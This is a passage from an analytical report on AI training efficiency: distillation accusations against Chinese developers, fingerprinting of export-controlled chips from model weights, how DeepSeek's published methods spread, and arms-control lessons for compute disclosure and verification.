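| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model uses a fifth as many parameters per token as R1 and scores within five points of it on MATH, but trails it by more than 20 points on the other two tests. The smallest model does well on MATH but scores close to chance on GPQA, a test with four answer choices per question.

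Epoch AI therefore looked at a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold but probably not tenfold.

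A several-fold saving is large enough to account for everything the previous section left unexplained. A threefold saving is worth about five months of lead on the Institute for Progress scale.

Distillation may achieve less in practice. Distilled models can be better at the tests their developers had in mind than at other work, and OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. A leader can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Broad reasoning ability generally requires reinforcement learning, so a developer that distills still has to build and run a reinforcement learning system.

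The Qwen experiment was also an unusually favourable case, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning to train on. Companies distilling a rival's model may get only its final answers, or have to find a way to make it reveal its reasoning. Leading developers distill too, and Toner notes that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The trailing developer's special advantage is that it can distill from a model someone else paid to develop.

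### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The prompts focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would make good training data for a reasoning model. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that its grades could guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a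 new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

This is good evidence that distillation took place, but how much it explains about efficiency depends on how many tokens were collected. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it collected a little over 1 billion tokens, less than the amount needed to distill R1. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The traffic that Anthropic found could therefore explain a good deal about MiniMax but much less about DeepSeek, whose methods are the main reason people believe Chinese developers are efficient.

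DeepSeek may have collected more model outputs than Anthropic found, since Anthropic could see only its own services and may have missed some accounts. According to an OpenAI disclosure that Just Security quotes, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs and used disguised third-party routes to get around OpenAI's restrictions. A small amount of carefully chosen data can also affect a model more than its share of the training tokens suggests.

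Anthropic claims that the three companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but it does not estimate how much the data improved their models. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the claim to defend export controls, which would look less effective if Chinese developers had caught up through innovation.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu, to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six have taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop models.

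The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how hard the companies tried to get the data, not how much their models gained from it. Billions of tokens would be plenty for the final stages of training but would be only a tiny part of the text from which a model learns language and facts. For example, the advisory says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 only about a month before Moonshot announced K3, so that data can hardly have shaped more than the end of K3's training.

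The dates are a bigger problem in DeepSeek's case. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of them came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out even after the period the advisory gives. These later models could have contributed to updates, but only older ones such as GPT-4o could have helped with the original V3 and R1. The evidence is therefore weakest for the two models that made DeepSeek famous for efficiency.

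Help Net Security reported in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, as Osmonbekov reported. This general denial does not explain the account records that Anthropic described.

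Both explanations can be partly right. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that the evidence of distillation was strong but its contribution unclear. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and described their engineers as innovative. The advisory came five months later, but its list of models and subjects does not measure how much distillation contributed.

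### Chips identified from published weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that several Chinese developers had used chips they had not reported. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the weights (parameters) of models that anyone can download. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, the generation that includes the H800 and H100.

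The analysis relies on how training begins. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The chip splits this job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 processing units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

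Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore leaves its numbers in different places on different chips.

Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced the unchanged numbers. Six models matched Blackwell: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper. K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training, so the six models may come from only five large training runs.

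DePue then repeated the process on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. According to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), another 16 rows matched closely and training had partly altered the remaining eight. An older H100 reproduced none of V4-Flash's preserved rows. It did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values in V3, which the B300 could not. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

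Chance is not a plausible explanation for matches this strong. The only alternative DePue identified is AMD's MI300X, which can imitate the Blackwell layout with about half its processing units switched off. He ruled this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values on which the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, because a developer would have had to set up every chip in the cluster in the same odd way.

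The analysis identifies the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could create them on a few Blackwell chips and then train on something else, so Unemployment Labs says the result "supports, without proving" the claim that Blackwell chips did the training. The analysis does not show who owned the chips or where they were. It also cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it confirms that DeepSeek started V3 on Hopper chips but not that they were H800s, the version with slow connections.

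Outside checks have been limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, relays an analysis by the outlet New Runtime two days after publication. The analysis found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, excluding V4-Pro and K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the companies in the coverage it reviewed.

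### What the chips change about measured efficiency

A faster chip finishes a training run sooner but does not change the number of operations in it. Based on its published size and token count, V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, whether DeepSeek used Hopper or Blackwell chips. Comparisons between individual models therefore hold even if DePue is right about the training.

DePue's estimates of how many chips each developer used add nothing to those comparisons, because he calculated them from the developers' own figures for model size and training text. They therefore cannot show that a run used more compute than those figures imply. The estimates are also uncertain. DePue assumed that the chips ran at 35 percent of their maximum speed, in most cases for two to three months, and arrived at 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. The Russian report gives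 3,000 for V4-Pro and 4,500 for Kimi K3, while DePue's table of best estimates gives at most 3,000 for K3.

Unreported chips matter more for estimates that start from a company's or country's total compute. If the true total were 1.5 times the counted total, an apparent fourfold efficiency advantage would shrink to about 2.7-fold. But analysts may already have counted some of these Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress's sixteenfold ratio includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and DePue's evidence is consistent with the Blackwell chips being rented.

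Blackwell chips also cannot explain every Chinese developer's performance. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, yet CAISI rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### Disclosing a borrowed advantage

If a trailing developer's progress came from distillation or uncounted chips, the leader would learn little from disclosure. Capabilities distilled from Claude, for example, originally came from Anthropic.

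The apparent factor of four for the developer at the beginning of this section consisted of distillation (2), uncounted chips (1.33) and its own methods (1.5). If the leader has sixteen times that developer's counted chips and no secret methods, it has a fourfold advantage in effective compute. That advantage would rise to sixfold if the trailing developer disclosed its methods. It would rise to sixteenfold if the whole factor of four had come from secret methods.

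However, "the leader" is several companies that keep secrets from one another. The advisory describes Chinese developers as collecting the best features of each American model. Anthropic could learn something about GPT from a dataset built this way, or OpenAI something about Claude. The same applies to stolen methods. Toner recalls an attacker who took information about OpenAI's development work in 2023. If a method obtained like that were disclosed, OpenAI would learn nothing new, but Google might benefit.

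The trailing developer could lose more because records of its training data would show which accounts and intermediaries it had used. The leader could then block them or deliberately give them worse answers, as the advisory already recommends for suspected cases. In the example, the leader's advantage would rise from six to twelve once the trailing developer also had to train new models without distillation. The leader would have gained most of that without learning any new method.

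Disclosure would also embarrass a company known for ingenuity, which would have to show how much it owed to its competitors, and a government that had called the accusations groundless, which would have to explain the records. Developers would therefore resist disclosure whether they had valuable secret methods or mostly borrowed capabilities, so resistance is poor evidence that a developer has better algorithms.

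## Observed spread: how published methods reached other developers

The argument about disclosure assumes that the leader lacks the trailing developer's methods and could use them after seeing them. DeepSeek's publications partly test these assumptions, because the company voluntarily disclosed much of what a rule might force others to disclose, and competitors have had up to two and a half years to respond.

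### Amodei's forecast

About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). It describes progress in efficiency as a series of "compute multipliers", his term for the factors by which efficiency improves. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. He guessed that together they make a given capability about four times cheaper each year.

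By that measure, V3 was not unusual. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. At the usual pace, the cost of training an equally good model would have fallen by a factor of three to four by the time of V3. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a further factor of two, so one-eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. V3's reported $5.6 million fits if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If costs fall only threefold a year, V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost roughly $26 million to $34 million. But Anthropic has not published the exact cost, and the factor of two is Amodei's own judgement.

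He still credited DeepSeek with real innovations in managing the key-value cache and in pushing mixture of experts further. If American companies had not already found these, he expected both American and Chinese developers to use them "soon" in training runs costing billions of dollars. This is the transfer that a trailing developer fears. Yet he also wrote that American companies would match V3's cost through their own progress. Both claims can be true if DeepSeek's methods partly overlapped with those of American companies.

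Amodei gave an example of such overlap in an interview with ChinaTalk the following month. He said Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that a developer could work around the slow connections between chips like the H800 during training.

He has a stake in the question, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend export controls. If V3 was ordinary progress, the controls had not failed, and if better methods make every chip more valuable, the controls matter more. Because both claims help his case, what developers did afterwards is better evidence.

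### Documented adoption

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see its design, which makes adoption by open developers fairly easy to trace. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues these designs. Of the 101 models he counted in September 2026 for *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 24 used latent attention or a close relative. Five were DeepSeek's own, 15 came from other Chinese companies, and the other four came from Mistral in France (two), Sarvam in India (one) and Motif in South Korea (one). None of the 24 was American, though the American chipmaker AMD had used latent attention in a small research model, Instella-MoE, that July.

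The table shows when some of DeepSeek's methods appeared in other developers' models.

| Method | DeepSeek's publication | Later models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | May 2024 (V2) | Kimi K2 (mid-2025), Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), Zhipu's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5 (February 2026) |
| V3's version of mixture of experts | December 2024 (V3) | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |
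| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | December 2025 (V3.2) | GLM-5 (February 2026), a preview of Tencent's Hy4 (August 2026), Mistral Large 4 (October 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash (November 2026) |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | December 2025 | Motif 3 Beta (July 2026), GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026), ERNIE 5.5 Flash (November 2026) |
| Heavily compressed attention | April 2026 (V4) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash (November 2026) |

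GLM-5 and Ling 2.5, which both use latent attention, came out 21 months after DeepSeek-V2, according to the release dates in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Huxiu says the method reached these two models and Kimi K2 within about a year, which is roughly right only for Kimi K2.

Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), explains why a published method can take that long to adopt. Zhipu already used grouped-query attention, an older way of saving memory in which several attention heads (the parallel units that do the comparing) share one set of keys and values. When it tried latent attention instead, its test model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 53.3 to 48.9. Latent attention did not work well with Muon, the rule Zhipu used for adjusting parameters. Applying Muon separately to each head raised the score to 51.8.

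Zhipu then had to change the number of heads, because DeepSeek had chosen it to suit the H800. *GLM-5* calls that number "inappropriate for other hardware." Zhipu used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept training compute the same but reduced the compute needed to run the model.

Sparse attention was much easier to adopt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method, in which a small, fast component called an indexer selects the earlier tokens that receive full attention. Zhipu added it to a base model that had already finished its main training. The conversion took a short warm-up and 20 billion tokens of further training, about a fiftieth of the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used for the same step. Zhipu also didn't have to repeat DeepSeek's failed attempts. The new version did better than the old one on two of four long-text tests, worse on one and the same on the other.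 According to Zhipu, it cuts the computation for attention on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Other developers also improved the methods they adopted. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, runs the indexer once and reuses its choices in the next three layers, and Tencent and Mistral later reused choices across layers too. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports a further speedup of up to 14.5 percent in text generation, in tests on DeepSeek's V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-5. DeepSeek can adopt these improvements as freely as anyone else, so publishing has given it access to some improved methods as well as a better reputation.

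Mistral is the clearest European case. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes Large 3 as a mixture of experts with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, very close to V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. Red Hat's guide for business users, *About Mistral 3 large language models*, describes the design as V3's with fewer and larger experts. The instructions for Mistral Small 4 include selecting software written for latent attention. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the company's page on its next large model, describes a "granular" mixture of experts with more than a trillion parameters. According to Raschka's entry, the model also uses a modified form of DeepSeek's sparse attention.

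Training methods are harder to trace because the weights do not reveal them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* credits DeepSeek with group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. In July 2026, the US company Cisco released a small model that finds software vulnerabilities, and outsiders know it was trained with this algorithm only because Cisco disclosed it.

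### What the leaders use

These cases show that developers can use DeepSeek's published methods. They are much weaker evidence that the leader would use them, since most of the adopters also trail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely describe the designs of their main models, and no public document confirms that any of them uses latent attention.

Among the leaders' open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4 use grouped-query attention, as do Meta's recent open models. Nvidia replaces most attention layers with Mamba-2, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text. Raschka estimates that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra stores 12 kibibytes for each token of text, compared with 93 for GLM-5.2, which uses latent attention.

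Meta's large model of October 2026 stores 248 kibibytes per token, but 46 of its 62 layers keep only recent text. If every layer stores the same amount per token, each additional token in a long text adds only about 64 kibibytes. Nvidia and Meta therefore had other ways to get most of the memory saving that latent attention is known for, and they probably needed little from DeepSeek's paper. This is weak evidence about GPT or Claude, because a company may keep its best ideas out of the models it gives away.

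Mixtures of many small experts have become common in American open models. Meta's model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one of Nvidia's uses 22 of 512. Both companies may have learned from DeepSeek-V3, or they may equally have developed Google's older idea on their own.

Similar designs do not prove copying. Within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, Nvidia, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab and Zhipu each presented a model that passes text through some of its layers more than once. That was too little time to copy one another's releases, so they more likely drew on the same earlier research or reached the idea separately. The same could be true of a leading developer whose model resembles DeepSeek's.

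American companies have also used Chinese weights directly. Huxiu reports that the programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and Raschka lists a version of Kimi K3 that the American company Fireworks retrained to reason more briefly. A company that starts from someone else's weights gets the efficiency of the design without reproducing the method. This is valuable to a company that cannot afford to train such a model, but worth little to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have stronger models of their own.

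Amodei's forecast is therefore unconfirmed for the leaders' largest runs, where it matters most. The leaders may be using DeepSeek's methods in those runs, they may have had equivalents all along, or they may have found the methods not worth adopting. In the last two cases, DeepSeek's efficiency factor was smaller than it looked even before publication.

### Copying a result before anyone explains it

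Trailing developers also adopt methods from the leader, sometimes before the leader has published them. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. According to Epoch AI, several other companies produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea within two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than these intervals.

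Reasoning models may have been unusually easy to copy. Amodei said this kind of reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could build one, and he thought R1 had probably cost very little once V3 existed. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 supports that estimate. He expected copying to become harder quickly as companies raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars.

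Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to matching it in about seven months with RoseTTAFold, which they published in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind published its full method. Until then the team knew the general outline, including that AlphaFold 2 used attention and learned to go from related protein sequences to a structure in a single system, but not the exact architecture or training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. The undisclosed details probably account for part of that difference, although AlphaFold 2 may also have used twice the compute.

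Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners are said to have broken soon after the first one did. Knowing that something is possible changes which projects are worth paying for. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 40 if it succeeds. A company that sees a one-in-five chance of success expects a return of 8, so it doesn't fund the project. If a rival's result raises the chance to three in four, the expected return is 30. Once researchers know the idea can work, a failed experiment more likely means that they made a mistake than that the idea is wrong, so they keep looking for the mistake.

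The same effect works against a trailing developer with a secret. When it releases a model that is surprisingly good for its cost, the leader learns that such efficiency is possible and can assign its larger research staff to find out how. If the trailing developer then explains its method, the time this saves the leader depends on how hard the method is to rediscover.

Trailing developers still do their own research, even though they copy published methods. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Studies of other industries also suggest that knowledge passing between competitors has a moderate effect. Epoch AI cites one in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by technologically similar firms was associated with a 2 to 3 percent rise in a company's market value.

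### Which methods travel

Zhipu could adopt DeepSeek's attention designs and the Muon optimizer because a paper can specify each of them completely. But Zhipu had to resolve the conflict between the two itself.

Other advantages are harder to pass on. Companies build large collections of training environments (simulated tasks with automatic grading) to train AI agents. A paper can explain how such a collection works, but the reader still has to build or buy thousands of tasks. A rule could require a developer to hand over the files, but it could not so easily transfer the experience gained from very large training runs, such as knowing which early warnings to take seriously. That knowledge mostly spreads when people change jobs, and Huxiu describes this happening among Chinese companies.

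Engineering for particular hardware transfers poorly even between similar models. *Multi-layer Indexer* describes a specialized program that speeds up DeepSeek's V3.2. On GLM-5, which has the same kind of sparse attention, that program is slower than another way of arranging the same work. Zhipu also adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, but those adaptations are of almost no use to an American company that can buy Nvidia's newest chips.

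The known strengths of trailing developers are mainly architectures that save memory and computation, and engineering for restricted or Chinese chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese developers concentrate on model efficiency. The architectures work well for other developers too, but their inventors have already published most of them. The leader would have little use for the chip-specific engineering, though it is less widely known. Disclosing either would therefore harm the trailing developer less than the quality of the work suggests.

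But this difference also reduces what a trailing developer would gain from the leader's disclosure, because the leader's advantages are more likely to lie in training environments and experience at scale. In the earlier example, the leader's secrets were worth a factor of four and the trailing developer's a factor of two, and complete mutual disclosure cut the leader's advantage from 20 to 10. If only a factor of two of the leader's four can be transferred, while all of the trailing developer's methods can, the advantage stays at 20. If less than a factor of two can be transferred, the trailing developer falls further behind, even though the leader's secrets were worth more.

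The time needed to adopt a method depends on whether a developer can add it to an existing model. GLM-5 came out about two months after the V3.2 report, although DeepSeek had released an experimental version of V3.2 before the report. Moonshot similarly replaced the attention in 24 layers of Kimi K3 with DeepSeek's sparse attention and released the result as K3.1-Pro a little over three months after K3. A method that has to be in place from the start of training takes at least one full training run to adopt, which Epoch AI assumes is about three months.

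The longer intervals in the table partly reflect developers' choices. According to Huxiu, several Chinese laboratories accept a change only if it improves efficiency by more than 20 percent, so they may know of a method for a long time without using it. The short intervals, of two to five months, better indicate how fast a determined leader could adopt a method. That is little protection unless the method would be out of date within a year anyway.

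### Moves toward closed release

Methods have spread this far because developers chose to publish, and they may stop. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that begin with open weights often give them up when they need to make a profit. The record for 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, and in April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that it was becoming more closed. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but after R1 it released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

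Meta has changed course more than once on open models. After Zuckerberg defended them in 2024, the company reportedly considered abandoning its open Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model, then planned a closed release for the next generation. But Raschka's catalogue includes a 30-billion-parameter Meta model from August 2026 and the much larger one from October.

More developers now write their own licences. Moonshot released a Kimi model in June 2026 under a slightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence, then wrote its own licence for K3 in July. Tencent put the Hy4 preview under the standard Apache licence in August and the finished model under its own in November. Mistral made the same change between Large 3 and Large 4. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4.

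A licence can limit who may sell services based on a model, but it does not prevent a competitor from studying the design. Methods that are visible in the weights will therefore keep spreading under the new licences. But a Chinese developer that stopped publishing both weights and papers would build up an undisclosed efficiency factor with each new method, and would then have more reason to resist a disclosure rule than DeepSeek has today.

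## Disclosure and verification proposals: what each would reveal

DeepSeek chose what to publish, but under an agreement or a law someone else would decide, and how much disclosure harmed a developer would depend on what it had to reveal and to whom. States negotiating over weapons face a similar difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that most attempts to limit arms fail because the monitoring needed to prove a state's compliance would also expose that state to harm. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

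### How monitoring can sink an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that the first state would rather comply than cheat. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned by attacking or building up its own forces. If no level of monitoring does both, no agreement is possible.

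Leaving aside the lower value of future rewards, the arming state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward the state loses once the other side finds out, G is how much better off it is with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort.

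Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need a 22 percent chance of detecting it, and if it has a 20 percent chance, they need 62.5 percent. Faster cheating therefore requires more intrusive monitoring, which usually reveals more. If monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always find an acceptable agreement, even with imperfect monitoring.

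One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not track these small, mobile weapons, so the treaty needed inspections. In the first round of talks, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, because inspectors in their factories could have learned about missiles that the treaty would still allow. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have exposed stealth technology and radar to Soviet spying.

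In the second round, the United States asked for intrusive inspections at only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

A forbidden AI training run is like the banned missile, and a developer's methods are like the permitted missiles made in the same factory. Both changes that rescued the missile treaty have counterparts in AI. Verification hardware could reveal only the agreed information, as the sensor did. A developer could also find that its secrets are worth less than it thought because the leader already has them.

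Commercial secrets have obstructed arms control before. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to gather information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring harms a state only if the other side breaks the agreement. The trade-off is worse for AI, because a leader that learns a trailing developer's efficiency method can use it in permitted models, which harms the trailing developer even if the agreement holds.

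### Compute totals

The naval arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. They limited large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could count them. Large data centres are almost as hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably check whether another state is following rules on AI training without that state's cooperation. In the mildest form of cooperation, each developer would declare how much compute it used for a training run.

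Declared compute totals and public test scores would reveal the size of an efficiency advantage but not what it consists of. Suppose the leader declares 10²⁶ FLOP for its best model and the trailing developer declares 10²⁵. Judging by the leader's smaller models, a model it trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would score 60 percent on some test. The trailing developer's model scores 65.5 percent.

In the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds of a score. The difference in log-odds between 60 and 65.5 percent is 0.24, so the trailing developer is about twice as efficient as the leader (10^(0.24/0.789) ≈ 2). Small errors in the score change this estimate substantially. A score of 63 percent would imply a factor of 1.4, and 68 percent a factor of 2.8.

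This factor of two is the ratio of their undisclosed efficiency factors, a₂/a₁. It is consistent with the factors of four and two in the earlier example, but also with factors of two and one. If neither side had distilled the other's models, both would now know which side would lose from complete mutual disclosure, and how much. Neither would know, though, what it would lose by disclosing alone.

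The leader would not learn which methods to copy, because several different methods would produce exactly these figures. Examples include a new attention design that doubled efficiency, better data that improved it 1.6 times combined with an optimizer that improved it 1.25 times, and distillation that halved the compute needed.

The total would still be useful to the leader, because it would show that such efficiency is possible. It could also reveal a weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop relying on British protection if it learned of the shortage. A developer known for efficiency might similarly worry about disclosing an honest total if it had used more chips than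 people thought.

Efficient methods also make limits on compute harder to enforce. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If an inspector can account for 95 percent of those operations, at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ could have gone to undeclared work, or two-fifths of V3's training compute. But if secret methods make each operation worth two of the leading developer's, the unaccounted-for 5 percent could accomplish as much as 2.6 × 10²⁴ of the leader's operations. A leader that suspects such methods will want either stricter accounting or disclosure of the methods.

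### Summaries of design and training

The European Union already asks for more than a total. Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Model Documentation Form* separates what a developer owes to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities, and to companies that build products on the model. These are the entries most relevant to efficiency, with the recommended lengths:

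| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | 20 words | 20 words |
| Main design choices | 100 words | 100 words | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training process | 400 words | 400 words | Nothing |
| Reasons for training choices | 200 words | 200 words | Nothing |
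| How the developer obtained and selected data | 300 words | 300 words | Nothing |
| How it processed the data | 300 words | 300 words | 300 words |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range of months | Nothing |

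The AI Office receives the entries only if it asks for them. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must request entries through the AI Office. All recipients must keep trade secrets confidential and protect them against cyberattack. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

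Rounding also gives the developer some protection. In the example above, the AI Office would know the trailing developer's total to within about 5 percent, but a national authority would know only that the nearest power of ten was 10²⁵. The true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The developer's efficiency could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 6 times the leader's, and the authority could not tell which of the two was more efficient.

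A rival could learn a little from the form by becoming a customer. In the 20 words on architecture, a developer might disclose only that the model is a transformer with a mixture of experts. The 300 words on data processing could be more useful to a rival, since much of the progress in efficiency may come from better data. But the form requires only a general description of steps such as cleaning the text, and a developer can describe its filters without giving the settings that make them work.

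Even if the whole form leaked, a rival would usually learn much less from it than from DeepSeek's papers. The sample answer on training lists the optimizer, the number of passes through the data, and a second stage based on human preferences. But a short text can contain a valuable idea. The rule behind DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections, for example, fits in a sentence. A developer with a secret like that would have good reason to keep its answers vague.

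The documentation duties also have an exemption for models released under free and open-source licences that meet certain conditions, unless the models pose systemic risk. Most leading Chinese companies release their models openly, so the exemption could free some of them from duties that American developers of closed models have, though the most capable open models may not qualify.

### Code, logs and weights

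Inspectors who could read training code and logs would see most of what DeepSeek has withheld, including its complete training system and the designs it tried and rejected. They could pass on much of this without copying any files, because an experienced engineer can remember how an attention design works or which of two approaches failed. But they could not memorize a dataset or a large collection of training environments.

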